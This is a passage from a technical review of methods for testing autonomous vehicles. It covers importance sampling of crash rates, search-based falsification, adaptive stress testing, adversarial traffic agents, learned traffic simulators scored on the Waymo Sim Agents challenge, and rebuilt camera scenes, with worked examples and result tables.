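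The scoring rule lets a network that generates its own training runs improve its score by avoiding crashes with large weights, which are then missing from the estimate. Feng and colleagues found that a network trained this way underestimated the crash rate, so they collected the training runs with a fixed rule instead. Under that rule, the selected vehicle made the dangerous manoeuvre 1% of the time.

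The table compares the number of test runs needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%.

| Setting | Ordinary traffic | Learned traffic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane motorway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Three-lane motorway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |

On the short motorway, the simulated car crashed 0.16 times per million runs in ordinary traffic and 3,210 times per million with the learned traffic. After weighting, the two crash rates and the breakdowns by crash type agreed within the precision of the test. This is strong evidence that the method had not missed a major failure region. The run counts exclude training, which used 500 processor cores.

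Feng and colleagues also drove a real car on two test tracks in Michigan while it reacted to simulated traffic. They needed 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other, compared with more than 20 million in ordinary traffic. The paper's headline figure of 100,000 times faster comes from this comparison. They had simplified the traffic models for these tests because the full models would still have required about 10,000 laps. The car also received the other vehicles' positions by radio, so the tests did not cover errors in its cameras or lidar. The thousandfold reduction in simulation is the more useful figure, but it isn't directly comparable with O'Kelly and colleagues' 2 to 20 times, because O'Kelly's team counted dangerous events that were much more common than these crashes.

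Choosing the critical moments requires predicting how the tested car will react. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, by Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024), shows that a wrong prediction can make the estimated crash rate inaccurate. In an earlier system, they designed dangerous traffic using a simulated stand-in for the tested car. When the stand-in drove more cautiously than the tested car, the estimated crash rate never reached the true one, because the tests rarely included situations where the stand-in was safe but the tested car crashed.

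Yang and colleagues solved this by combining three stand-ins with different driving styles. Their estimates were correct for all three cars they tested, with 27 to 36 times fewer runs than testing in ordinary traffic would need. Adjusting the mixture to each car increased the reduction to 43 to 46 times. The result is less impressive for one of the cars, the only one identical to a stand-in.

### The traffic model behind every estimate

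All these methods estimate how often the system fails in the traffic the tester has assumed. If dangerous cut-ins are really twice as common as assumed, the true failure rate from cut-ins is twice the estimate, and doing more runs won't correct it. The error bar covers only random sampling error.

The rare events that matter most here have the fewest recorded examples. If a developer has 100,000 recorded cut-ins, none of the kind that makes the car fail, the formula from the mileage calculation rules out only rates above 3 in 100,000 at 95% confidence. A tester who assumes a rate of one in a million could therefore be wrong by a factor of 30 and still report an error of 10%.

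Fitting a smooth curve to the data can still give unreliable estimates of rare failures. Suppose the system fails only when another driver brakes at least five standard deviations harder than average. Under a fitted normal curve, this happens 0.29 times in a million. If the true standard deviation is 10% larger than the fitted one, braking that hard happens 2.7 times in a million, although the two curves look much alike over the range of ordinary braking.

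Even the choice of simulator can partly determine the estimated failure rate. The default driver models in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator, are designed never to crash, so Feng and colleagues had to build new ones from recorded driving. O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that recordings of human traffic also can't show how people behave around automated cars. Moss and colleagues say that their estimate for the runway detector depends largely on the distribution they assumed, and Sinha and colleagues warn that a mismatch with reality could lead to overconfidence.

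A tester can at least measure how much the estimate depends on the assumed traffic distribution. That distribution appears only in the numerator of each weight, so the tester can replace it and recalculate the estimate from the same runs, provided they include enough of the scenarios that the new distribution makes more common. If a plausible change in the frequency of short gaps triples the estimated failure rate, recording more short-gap cut-ins will improve the estimate more than running more simulations.

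Comparisons between software versions are more reliable than absolute failure rates, because an assumption that doubles both versions' estimated rates leaves their ratio unchanged. But the errors don't cancel if an update removes failures in common situations and adds new ones in situations that the recordings barely cover.

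## Searching for the situations that break the system

Engineers need an estimate of how often a car fails, and they also need examples of failures so that they can fix them. A tester can find examples by searching for dangerous scenarios, using the result of each run to choose the next scenario.

### Any failure or the most likely failure

Falsification means searching for any scenario that makes the system violate its specification. In the notation of the previous section, where f(x) is the safety measure for scenario x and γ is the failure threshold, the task is to

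find any x such that f(x) ≤ γ.

This is often too easy to be useful. As Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, an oncoming car can always swerve into the tested car's lane at the last moment. Most-likely-failure analysis therefore looks for the failure with the highest probability in real traffic, g(x):

maximise g(x) subject to f(x) ≤ γ.

The survey by Corso and colleagues gives a score that combines finding a failure with finding the most likely failure. For a safe run, the score is a measure such as the closest distance between the cars. For a failed run, it is −g(x), where g(x) is how likely the run is. The search minimizes this score, so any crash ranks ahead of any near miss, and a common crash ranks ahead of a rare one.

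Neither task gives a failure rate. Falsification ignores how often a failure would happen on the road. Finding the most likely failure limits how probable each other failure can be, as Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) note in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, but it doesn't limit their total probability. Suppose the most likely failure has a probability of one in a billion, and 10,000 other failures each have half that probability. The total is about 5 in a million, or about 5,000 times the probability of the most likely failure. The share of runs that fail during a search doesn't estimate the failure rate either, because the search concentrates on dangerous scenarios.

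### Evolutionary search and fuzzing

Evolutionary search keeps the most dangerous scenarios found so far and makes new ones from them. For the cut-in, it might work like this:

1. Draw 50 cut-ins at random and run them.
2. Keep the ten in which the cars came closest.
3. Make 50 new cut-ins by taking each parameter from one of two kept cut-ins, which is called crossover.
4. Mutate the new cut-ins by changing some of their values slightly.
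5. Run them and return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

The late-braking system from the section on failure criteria waits a second and then brakes at 6 m/s². With a gap of 12 metres and a speed difference of 4 m/s, it comes no closer than 6.7 metres to the other car. With a gap of 20 metres and a speed difference of 9 m/s, it comes within 4.3 metres. Crossover can combine the 12-metre gap with the 9 m/s difference, and the system then crashes. The crash is a real fault, because a car that braked immediately at 4 m/s² would have stopped closing the gap with almost 2 metres to spare.

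Crossover can also combine the longer gap with the smaller speed difference, producing a scenario much safer than either original. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as a heuristic that does not guarantee finding the most dangerous scenario.

Fuzzing tests software by running it on many altered inputs. Guided fuzzing makes further changes to the inputs that score best, so it is often a form of evolutionary search. SafePlanner, which found faults in Apollo's planner, works this way. Kim and colleagues first read Apollo's code to find which switches between driving situations its planner allows, such as from following a lane to handling a stop sign. They found 80 and could test 30. They combined those 30 with up to 32 types of behaviour by one other vehicle to make 712 starting scenarios.

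SafePlanner then changes the other vehicle's position, manoeuvre and speed. Its score combines the average distance between the vehicles with how far the tested vehicle strays from the centre of its lane and how far it points away from the lane's direction. The two lane measures help the search find planning faults that don't bring the vehicles close together.

One such fault stopped the car from reaching its destination lane. Apollo allowed a lane change only if the centres of the two lanes were less than 3.8 metres apart, and on this road they were 3.88 metres apart. The car gave no warning that it couldn't change lanes. A search that varied the other vehicle's driving but not the tested car's route could easily have missed this fault.

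### Bayesian optimisation

An evolutionary search may need thousands of runs, which is impractical if each takes several minutes. Bayesian optimisation reduces the number by fitting a surrogate model. Moss and colleagues also fitted one for the runway detector, but here the tester uses it to look for the worst case.

After a few dozen cut-ins, the surrogate can predict the closest distance for any untried combination of gap, speed difference and lane-change time. It also gives an uncertainty, which is larger for cut-ins unlike those already tested. A common rule is to run the cut-in with the lowest value of

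predicted distance − 2 × uncertainty.

Suppose the surrogate predicts a gap of 4 metres for one cut-in, with an uncertainty of 0.5 metres, and 6 metres for another, with an uncertainty of 3 metres. Subtracting twice the uncertainty from each prediction gives 3 and 0 metres, so the tester runs the second cut-in. Its predicted gap is larger, but the prediction is so uncertain that the cut-in could still end in a crash. The tester adds the result to the data, refits the surrogate and chooses again.

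The surrogate model in Bayesian optimisation usually assumes that similar scenarios have similar results. If the camera fails only within a narrow range of sun angles, a smooth surrogate may predict safe driving at every angle. Bayesian optimisation also becomes harder as the number of parameters grows, so it suits a cut-in with three parameters better than a junction where every vehicle's path can change.

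### Following the gradient

A gradient shows how a small change in each parameter would change the result. For the late-braking system, the closest distance in metres is

gap − v − v²/12,

where v is the speed difference in m/s. Shortening the gap by a metre brings the cars a metre closer. At a speed difference of 9 m/s, each extra 1 m/s brings them about 2.5 metres closer. A search that knows both numbers can change the gap and speed together in the most dangerous direction, instead of trying changes at random. This saves far more runs when the parameters are hundreds of points along several vehicles' paths.

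Calculating a gradient requires a differentiable simulator, one that lets the tester trace how a small change in an input affects the output. Most physics simulators aren't differentiable. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) adds that gradients are hard to carry through long runs because every step depends on the ones before.

KING, a 2022 method by Hanselmann and colleagues, avoids part of this problem by calculating gradients through a simple mathematical model of how cars move and using them to adjust other vehicles' paths toward the tested car. These gradients are approximate, so the tester still has to confirm any failure in the full simulator. Like the other methods, gradient search can also get stuck at a near miss where every small change looks safer, even though a larger change would cause a crash.

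### Training an adversary

The methods described so far usually choose a scenario before the run begins. A tester can instead use reinforcement learning to train an adversary that controls another vehicle and reacts to the tested car. If the tested car slows to leave room for a cut-in, the adversary can wait until the gap closes and then cut in.

At each moment, the adversary receives the positions and speeds of the vehicles and chooses how to steer, accelerate or brake. It gets a reward for moving closer to the tested car and a larger one for a collision. Once trained, it can often cause failures from starting positions it has not encountered.

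The choice of reward matters because the adversary may learn to come close to a crash without ever causing one. Even if it does cause crashes, it may do so in ways no real driver would.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to look for the most likely failure. Lee and colleagues developed it to test prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots about nearby aircraft and instructs them to climb or descend. They defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

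The method treats a test as a Markov decision process, a standard way of describing decisions made one after another. It has four parts:

- The state is everything in the simulation at one moment, including the aircraft and the system under test.
- The action is a disturbance, meaning a random event in the surroundings. In the ACAS X tests, the disturbances determined how pilots flew when they weren't following an instruction.
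- The transition is the simulator's calculation of the next state, one second later.
- The reward depends on how likely each disturbance is and on whether the run ends in failure.

The total reward for a run is

sum of log(probability of each disturbance) + R if the run fails, or − d if it doesn't.

Here R is a bonus for finding a failure, and d is the miss distance, which measures how far the run was from failure. For aircraft, d is the distance between them at their closest point. Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most likely failure gets the highest reward of any failure.

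To apply this to the cut-in, suppose the other driver makes six decisions in the three seconds after cutting in. Each time, the driver has a 90% chance of not braking, a 9% chance of braking gently and a 1% chance of braking hard. The table compares three illustrative runs.

| Other driver's decisions | Outcome | Probability | Reward if R = 0 | Reward if R = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes hard three times | Crash | 0.7 in a million | −14.1 | 85.9 |
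| Brakes gently five times | Crash | 5 in a million | −12.1 | 87.9 |
| Never brakes | Misses by 5 m | 53% | −5.6 | −5.6 |

Without a bonus, the harmless run would get the highest reward because it is so common. With a bonus of 100, both crashes get a higher reward than the harmless run, and the crash with gentle braking gets a higher reward than the one with hard braking because it is about seven times as likely.

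Lee and colleagues searched for the highest reward with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of the disturbances tried so far. Each iteration simulates one encounter. At every branch, the search chooses the disturbance with the highest value of

average reward so far + c√(ln N / n),

where N is the number of visits to that branch, n is the number of times the search has tried that disturbance there, and c sets how strongly it favours rarely tried ones. From time to time it also adds a new disturbance. When it reaches a point that isn't in the tree, it finishes the encounter with random disturbances and then updates the averages along the path.

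ACAS X came as a compiled program with a hidden internal state, so the search couldn't save the simulation's state and return to it later. Lee and colleagues solved this by having the search choose the seeds for the simulator's random number generator. The same sequence of seeds always produces the same encounter, so the search can return to any earlier point by replaying the seeds that led to it.

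The researchers ran 2,000 iterations of the search on each of 100 two-aircraft encounters and found a near mid-air collision in 18 of them. In several, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds between the first instruction and the pilot's response, so an aircraft told to climb was by then below the other one. They reported such findings to the ACAS X developers.

The 18% is the share of searches that found a failure, not the rate at which the system fails. In a separate set of nearly 6 million simulated encounters, another version of ACAS X had a near mid-air collision probability of about 0.017%. The other 82 searches are inconclusive, since the search may have missed a failure or there may have been none to find.

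Like failure-rate estimates, adaptive stress testing depends on accurate probabilities. Lee and colleagues found some failures in which pilots moved the opposite way from the instruction before obeying it, which they say pilots don't normally do. Koren and colleagues apply the same method to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing, where the search controls the pedestrian's movements and the errors in the car's sensors. If the model overestimates how often pedestrians suddenly sprint, the "most likely" failure may hardly ever happen.

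### How often random search comes close

A search method is worth its extra complexity only if it finds more failures than random search with the same budget. Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, repeated a study in which the MORLOT method had clearly outperformed random search. MORLOT trained an adversary to control the vehicle ahead, a pedestrian and the weather. The system under test was TransFuser, a neural network that drove a car in the CARLA simulator.

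The original comparison was unfair because it counted every collision that the simulator's sensors registered for MORLOT, but counted a collision for random search only if the calculated distance between two objects fell to zero. In most collisions, that distance came close to zero without reaching it. Giamattei and colleagues ran each method for four hours on each of three routes and repeated this 20 times. The table shows the average number of violations found per four-hour run. Violations include collisions, leaving the lane and failing to finish the route.

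| Route | MORLOT | Random search, original counting | Random search, same counting as MORLOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 1.70 | 6.20 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 5.50 | 15.35 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 1.10 | 5.30 |

MORLOT's advantage disappeared once both methods counted collisions the same way. MORLOT stored what it learned in a table with a row for each situation, described by the exact values of 19 variables. Exactly the same situation almost never occurred twice, so MORLOT could hardly learn anything.

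Giamattei and colleagues then trained a neural network, which can treat similar situations alike, to cause collisions with the vehicle ahead. It caused about twice as many collisions as random search on the straight and right-turn routes, but fewer than random search on the left turn. Because the network was rewarded for closeness, it had learned to steer toward the tested car, which rarely led to a collision on the left-turn route.

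Random search did less well against SafePlanner, finding four distinct faults in nine hours, 40% as many as the full method, and nothing new after the third hour. Removing either the scenarios based on Apollo's code or the evolutionary search reduced the number of faults found by 30%. This suggests that knowing how the software works helped about as much as the search did. However, Kim and colleagues compared SafePlanner only with reduced versions of itself. They reported one result for each, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

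Random search works well when failures take up a large part of the parameter space. If a tester draws gaps from 5 to 60 metres and speed differences from 0 to 10 m/s, with every value equally likely, the late-braking system crashes in about 7% of runs. Random search would find the first crash in about 14 runs on average, so a cleverer method could save very few runs. If only one run in 100,000 failed, a guided search could save many runs, provided its score improved as it approached the failure. Testers should therefore run random search first, or at least alongside any other method.

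### Crashes caused by the other vehicle

A search may produce many crashes only because it makes other drivers behave badly. Li and colleagues collected analyses of who caused the crashes that various test methods produced.

| Test method | Crashes analysed | Caused by other vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Random starts, other vehicles at constant speed | 1,109 | 100% |
| AV-Fuzzer | 192 | 79% |
| DriveFuzz | 31 | 32% |

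AV-Fuzzer and DriveFuzz are fuzzing tools for driving systems. In tests using adversaries trained by reinforcement learning, 6% to 37% of crashes were not the tested car's fault. These figures come from different systems and simulators, so they can't establish which method is best, but they show that a raw crash count can be badly misleading.

One remedy is to reward likely behaviour, as adaptive stress testing does. Another is to limit what the adversary can do, for example by penalising it for breaking traffic laws. *Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors* (Hao, Cui and colleagues, 2024) adds a reward for driving like the people in recorded traffic. Adversaries trained only to create danger had caused strange crashes, including rear-to-rear collisions. Testers can also discard crashes that no braking could have prevented.

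Li and colleagues recommend a stricter limit. They use short scenarios in which the tested car has to give way and everyone else follows the rules, and they calculate the hardest version that the car can still handle safely. For example, a tested car that starts from rest 20 metres before the point where it joins a main road, and can accelerate at 2.5 m/s², needs 4 seconds to get there and arrives at 10 m/s. In that time, a car on the main road travelling at the speed limit of 15 m/s covers 60 metres. If the tested car can brake at 5 m/s², it also needs 10 metres of clear road beyond the joining point to stop.

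The hardest safe merge therefore has the approaching car 60 metres away and a stationary car 10 metres past the joining point. If either distance is shorter, the tested car should wait. Because the tested car always has a safe option, it is at fault in any crash, and the tester can concentrate on distances near these limits. At junctions with yield signs, this method produced failures in 48% to 72% of test cases for seven of the eight driving systems that Li and colleagues tested. Many pulled out when there wasn't enough time.

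This is a good way to find clear faults, but testers also need some scenarios in which other drivers break the rules and the tested car has enough time and space to avoid a crash. Human drivers do run red lights, and a car that can brake in time to avoid them should do so, even though they are to blame.

### Finding the same failure repeatedly

A search that finds one failure tends to find many versions of it, because small changes to a dangerous scenario usually leave it dangerous. Li and colleagues report that DoppelTest, another testing tool, generated 52 scenarios that ended in accidents, but only four were distinct. The other 48 differed only in details that should not have affected the tested car. SafePlanner's 520 failures likewise included only 156 distinct cases, which had 15 causes.

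Giamattei and colleagues trained an adversary that learned to rely mainly on one method on the straight and right-turn routes. It drove the vehicle ahead into an obstacle at the side of the road, leaving that vehicle's tail in the tested car's lane. TransFuser couldn't avoid a vehicle that was partly blocking its lane. Finding this failure once is useful, but repeated crashes of the same kind add little.

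Testers can group similar failures afterwards, but by then they have used computing time to find them all. Novelty search avoids some of this waste by scoring runs higher when they differ from earlier ones. The tester chooses how to describe a run, for example by the angle and speed of impact, and the search looks for combinations far from any it has already found. Novelty search alone may find many unusual but harmless runs, so testers usually combine novelty with a measure of danger.

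Quality-diversity search keeps the best scenario of each kind. For the cut-in, a tester could divide crashes by which of the car's four sides was hit and by five ranges of impact speed, which makes 20 groups. The search keeps the most likely crash it has found in each group and changes these crashes to make new scenarios. A common rear-end crash then can't displace a rarer sideswipe. But the result depends on how the tester defines the groups. If they don't include the height of the sun, the search may discard a crash caused by glare because a more common crash hit the same side at a similar speed.

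*Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) presents a method meant to sample failures in proportion to how often they would occur. It calculates the probability of a crash from every possible state, working backward from crashes. Suppose another driver has a 99% chance of driving on, which leads to a crash 0.1% of the time, and a 1% chance of braking hard, which leads to a crash 20% of the time. The overall crash probability is about 0.3%, and two-thirds of it comes from hard braking. The method therefore makes the driver brake hard in two-thirds of its runs instead of 1%.

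Exact probabilities would give the ideal proposal distribution described in the previous section, but there are usually too many states to calculate them. In Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer's simulation, each vehicle can be in 900 states, which makes 810,000 combinations for two vehicles and about 600 trillion for five. They therefore calculate the probabilities for the tested car and one other vehicle at a time, and train a neural network to combine the results. Their method found more failures than plain sampling and the cross-entropy method, with both two and five vehicles.

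### Searching again after a software update

A new version of the software can pass every test stored from earlier failures and still have new faults, or be no safer than before. If it drives slightly slower, for example, it may arrive a second later at the place where another car cuts in, and so miss the danger altogether. Searching again from the old failures helps to show whether the fault is gone or now appears in different scenarios.

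Testers also can't assume a car that passes a hard test will pass easier ones. Li and colleagues found that five of their eight driving systems sometimes crashed in an easier version of a scenario they had already passed, for example with the approaching car farther away. This happened in 2% to 7% of test cases for the affected scenario types. Engineers who fix a crash at a gap of 12 metres should therefore also test gaps of 15 and 20 metres.

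A trained adversary can become outdated too, because it has learned the weaknesses of the version of the driving system it trained against. ADV-0, the method in *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving*, alternates between training the adversary and training the driving system, so the adversary keeps adapting as the system improves. It keeps the adversary's behaviour close to normal traffic. It also rewards the adversary for anything that lowers the driving system's score, so the adversary can find failures other than collisions, such as leaving the road.

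To find faults that an update has introduced, testers can use what Lee and colleagues call differential adaptive stress testing. It runs the old and new software in two copies of the simulator, using the same random seeds. The search gets a bonus if the new version fails and an equal penalty if the old one does, so it looks for likely situations that only the new version can't handle. Lee and colleagues used it to compare ACAS X with TCAS, the collision-avoidance system that ACAS X was designed to replace. ACAS X was safer overall, but a system that is safer on average can still fail to keep aircraft apart in situations where the older one would have succeeded.

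## Generating traffic and sensor data with learned models

Most simulated tests need other drivers who react to the tested car as people would. Drivers replayed from recordings don't react at all, and drivers that follow simple distance-keeping rules give way too readily. Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) describe both faults in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* and set up a public contest for simulated drivers that react without giving way too readily. Most entries were neural networks trained on recorded traffic.

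### Learning traffic from recordings

A learned traffic model works in short steps, often a tenth of a second long:

1. The model takes the map and the last second of everyone's movements.
2. It works out how likely each road user is to make each possible next movement, such as braking gently or drifting left.
3. The simulator draws one movement for each road user, while the system under test chooses its own.
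4. Everyone moves, and the new positions become part of the history for the next step.

In the earlier log replay example, a learned model controlling the car behind would probably have braked, because most recorded drivers braked when a gap shrank like that.

Many recent traffic models work like language models, with a vocabulary of short movements instead of words. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* presents one called SMART-R1. It first learns to predict the next movement in recorded traffic, then learns from traffic it has simulated itself. The second stage matters because small errors build up. If a simulated car drifts 30 centimetres toward the edge of its lane, it is where few recorded drivers were, so its next movement is likely to be worse. Montali and colleagues report that the winner of the first contest, in 2023, was the only entry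 that benefited from this kind of closed-loop training.

### Steering the traffic toward danger

A traffic model that copies everyday driving produces mostly everyday driving, so testers need a way to make it produce dangerous situations. One way is to guide a diffusion model, the type of model behind many image generators. Developers add random noise to recorded paths and train a network to remove it. To generate traffic, the network starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time until plausible paths remain. With guidance, the tester also shifts the paths slightly at each step to raise a risk score, for example by bringing another car closer to the tested one. Ideally, the chance of generating traffic x is then proportional to

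p(x) × e^(λr(x)),

where p(x) is the probability of x under the original model, r(x) is the risk score and λ sets the strength of the guidance.

Suppose the model gives another driver a 90% chance of staying in lane, a 9.9% chance of cutting in gently and a 0.1% chance of cutting in sharply. If the guidance multiplies these by 1, 10 and 1,000, the chances become about 31%, 34% and 35% after rescaling to total 100%. The sharp cut-in is now common, but a manoeuvre with almost no probability under the model, such as reversing down the motorway, stays rare unless λ is very large. Guided traffic resembles the proposals used in importance sampling, but practical guidance only approximates the formula, so the tester usually can't calculate accurate weights. Guidance is therefore better suited to finding failures than to estimating how often they happen.

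Another way is to search the traffic model for plausible collisions. *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021) does this with a method called STRIVE. Its traffic model represents each vehicle's next six seconds as a short list of numbers, which a decoder turns into a path that a car could physically drive. STRIVE starts from a recorded scene and jointly adjusts the numbers for every vehicle except the tested car. It tries to make one of them collide with the tested car while keeping the traffic probable, close to the recording and free of other collisions.

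STRIVE selects the attacking vehicle automatically. At each step, it concentrates on whichever vehicle is closest to hitting the tested car and relaxes the penalty on improbable driving for that vehicle. Rempe and colleagues found relaxing the penalty necessary because their training data contained no collisions, so the model assigned every crash a very low probability. The relaxed penalty makes the check on realism weakest for the vehicle that causes the crash.

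A simple rule-based planner crashed in 27.4% of the altered scenes, compared with 1.2% of the originals. STRIVE then searched for a path that would have avoided each crash and found one in 86.8% of cases. The search used the attacker's whole path, so some of the crashes it counted as avoidable may have been unavoidable for a car that had to react as events unfolded.

The crashes revealed a basic fault: the planner could not change lanes. Rempe and colleagues also used the crashes to retune the planner's settings. After retuning, its crash rate fell from 68.6% to 51.4% in a separate set of dangerous scenes but rose from 4.6% to 6.0% in ordinary scenes. When they gave the planner a second group of settings for dangerous moments, its crash rate was 4.6% in ordinary scenes and 54.3% in the dangerous ones.

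### Scoring realism in the Sim Agents challenge

Researchers usually compare learned traffic models on the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. Waymo's *Sim Agents* gives the rules. A model receives a map and one second of recorded movement, and generates 32 versions of the next eight seconds for everyone in the scene. Each scene has only one recorded future to compare them with, so the score measures how likely that future would be if the simulated ones were typical of real traffic. For one car's speed, the calculation works like this:

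1. Sort the simulated speeds into a histogram. There are 2,560 of them, from 32 runs of 80 steps.
2. For each of the 80 recorded speeds, find the share of simulated speeds in the same bin.
3. Take the geometric mean of these shares. If half are 0.4 and half are 0.1, the result is 0.2.

The current version does this for ten features. Four describe motion and cover speed, acceleration, angular speed and angular acceleration. Three describe interactions and cover collisions, distance to the nearest object and time to collision. The other three are leaving the road, distance to the road's edge and running a red light. For a yes-or-no feature, the likelihood is the share of simulated runs that match the recording. If the recorded car had no collision and the simulated one collided in 2 of 32 runs, the likelihood is 30/32, or about 0.94. The final score is a weighted average of the likelihoods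 for all ten features.

Even an exact copy of the recorded future scores below 1, because a car's speed changes over eight seconds, so its values fall into several bins. Submitting that copy 32 times scored 0.722 on the 2023 version. The table shows some published scores, which are comparable only within the same version.

| Traffic model | Version | Score |
|---|---|---|
| SMART-R1 | 2025 | 0.7855 |
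| TrajTok | 2025 | 0.7852 |
| VBD, a diffusion model | 2025 | 0.7200 |
| SUMO's rule-based drivers | 2024 | 0.653 |
| MVTE, the 2023 winner | 2023 | 0.645 |
| Constant speed and direction | 2023 | 0.287 |

The SMART-R1 and VBD scores come from *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026), the TrajTok score from *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) and the SUMO score from *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025). Waymo held no formal contest in 2026 but kept the leaderboards open. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents*, whose own controllable model scored 0.7145, reports that most of the top models give testers no way to control the traffic. The most realistic traffic by this measure is therefore not the easiest to steer into dangerous situations.

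The models in this challenge are given the starting positions of all road users. Waymo's *Scenario Generation* describes a harder task, in which the model receives only the map, the traffic lights, the tested car's movements and the number of other road users of each type. It must generate both the starting positions and the movements of those other road users.

### Why a high average says little about rare behaviour

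A failure-rate estimate may depend mostly on rare, dangerous manoeuvres, which the challenge can barely test. If real drivers make such a manoeuvre once in every million eight-second stretches of traffic, there is only about a 4% chance that the challenge's test set of 44,920 stretches includes an example. Scoring zero on that entire scene would lower a model's average by about 0.00002, less than a tenth of the gap between SMART-R1 and TrajTok. Thirty-two runs per scene are also too few to show whether a model produces a manoeuvre once in a thousand runs or once in a million.

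Models can also lose points for driving more safely than the recordings show. In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse scored a hypothetical driver that followed every recorded path exactly but never collided or left the road. It scored 0.72, which would have placed it 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard. In a sample of 5,000 scenes, 4.2% of the recorded paths included an apparent collision and 16.3% went off the road. Cornelisse attributes almost all of the apparent collisions to labelling errors. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) describes a scene in which noise made the recorded car appear to hit the road's edge, so a safer simulated driver scored much lower than one that copied the recorded path. Such cases made up about 6% of the validation scenes.

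The realism score hardly reflects how badly a simulated driver behaves within a run. When Cornelisse added one collision to each of the 32 runs, an otherwise perfect score fell from 0.82 to 0.57, but adding a collision at every moment of a single run barely changed the score. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), the model with the highest realism score, 0.755, had a worse collision rate than its competitors.

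Some developers now train models directly on the score. *RLFTSim* (2026), for example, uses a reward built from it, which could raise a model's average score without improving its rare behaviour. Other developers remove simulated futures that contain collisions. Montali and colleagues warn that this leaves out the distracted drivers found in real traffic and may also hide crashes that the tested car caused.

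A tester who wants to estimate failure rates should therefore also compare how often hard braking, near misses and crashes occur in simulated and real traffic. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) does part of this by counting collisions, departures from the road and traffic violations among all moving road users, while the official score covers only some of those road users.

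### Rebuilding a recorded street

Traffic models generate positions, but a system that drives directly from camera images also needs images. Testers can produce these by rebuilding a street from a recorded drive. Gaussian splatting represents the street as a huge number of soft, coloured blobs, each with its own position, size and transparency. Software adjusts the blobs until images of them match the recorded ones, and can then show the street from slightly different positions. Other neural rendering methods store the street in a neural network that gives the colour and density at each point. Testers can also rebuild each vehicle separately and move it around the scene.

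These methods work well near the recorded route. But if the tested car turns into a side street that the recording car only passed, the rendered images break down because the cameras never captured most of what the tested car should now see. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that driving systems predicted motion well in splatted scenes in open loop, and took this as evidence that the images were accurate. When one system, UniAD, drove in closed loop, its errors grew the further ahead it predicted. The open-loop result can't show whether the images stayed accurate once UniAD left the recorded route.

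*CriticalScenes* (Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang, 2026) turns ordinary recordings into dangerous encounters. The software picks a point on the recording car's route and plans a path that brings another vehicle there at the same moment, so repeating the recorded drive would cause a crash. It also plans an escape by steering or braking. It chooses vehicles that the cameras recorded from suitable angles, to avoid showing a side that no camera recorded. A separate program then repairs flaws in the images.

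Theocharous and colleagues made 1,060 attempts to generate scenarios from 53 recorded scenes, which yielded 188 usable scenarios. Rebuilding a scene took about an hour, and each further scenario took about three minutes. They used 100 of the scenarios to train two driving systems, UniAD and SparseDrive, to avoid collisions. They then tested the systems in NeuroNCAP, a separate closed-loop benchmark with a different renderer, with 2,000 runs for each version. The table shows the percentage of runs that ended in a collision.

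| Driving system | Head-on | Stationary vehicle | From the side | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, before | 90.2 | 33.1 | 76.8 | 66.7 |
| UniAD, after | 94.0 | 23.1 | 78.4 | 65.2 |
| SparseDrive, before | 69.0 | 56.3 | 32.8 | 52.7 |
| SparseDrive, after | 50.6 | 19.7 | 14.4 | 28.2 |

SparseDrive's collision rate almost halved, while UniAD's hardly changed. Open-loop tests on 20 scenarios kept out of training showed the opposite pattern. The average distance between the planned position three seconds ahead and the reference path fell from 16.8 to 2.0 metres for UniAD but rose from 2.0 to 2.4 metres for SparseDrive. SparseDrive's improvement in collision rate may be somewhat overstated, because Theocharous and colleagues used the training checkpoint with the best closed-loop performance.

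### What AlpaSim scores measure

AlpaSim, an open-source simulator from the chip company NVIDIA, runs driving systems in rebuilt scenes like these. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) used it in *Lao Siji* to compare several driving systems on 433 scenes. A run scored zero if the car caused a collision, left the road or strayed at least 4 metres from its route. Otherwise the score depended on how far the car got, with full marks for at least 80% of the distance in the recording. Lao Siji is also the name of their own system, which they built by further training openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program.

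| Driving system | Trained in closed loop in AlpaSim | Average score | Scenes with a score of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | No | 0.12 | 349 |
| AutoVLA | No | 0.19 | 299 |
| WA-JEPA | No | 0.33 | 245 |
| DrivoR | No | 0.35 | 217 |
| openpilot, as released | No | 0.38 | 247 |
| openpilot, after training on human drives | No | 0.77 | 91 |
| py123d_garage | Yes | 0.77 | 63 |
| Lao Siji | Yes | 0.91 | 35 |

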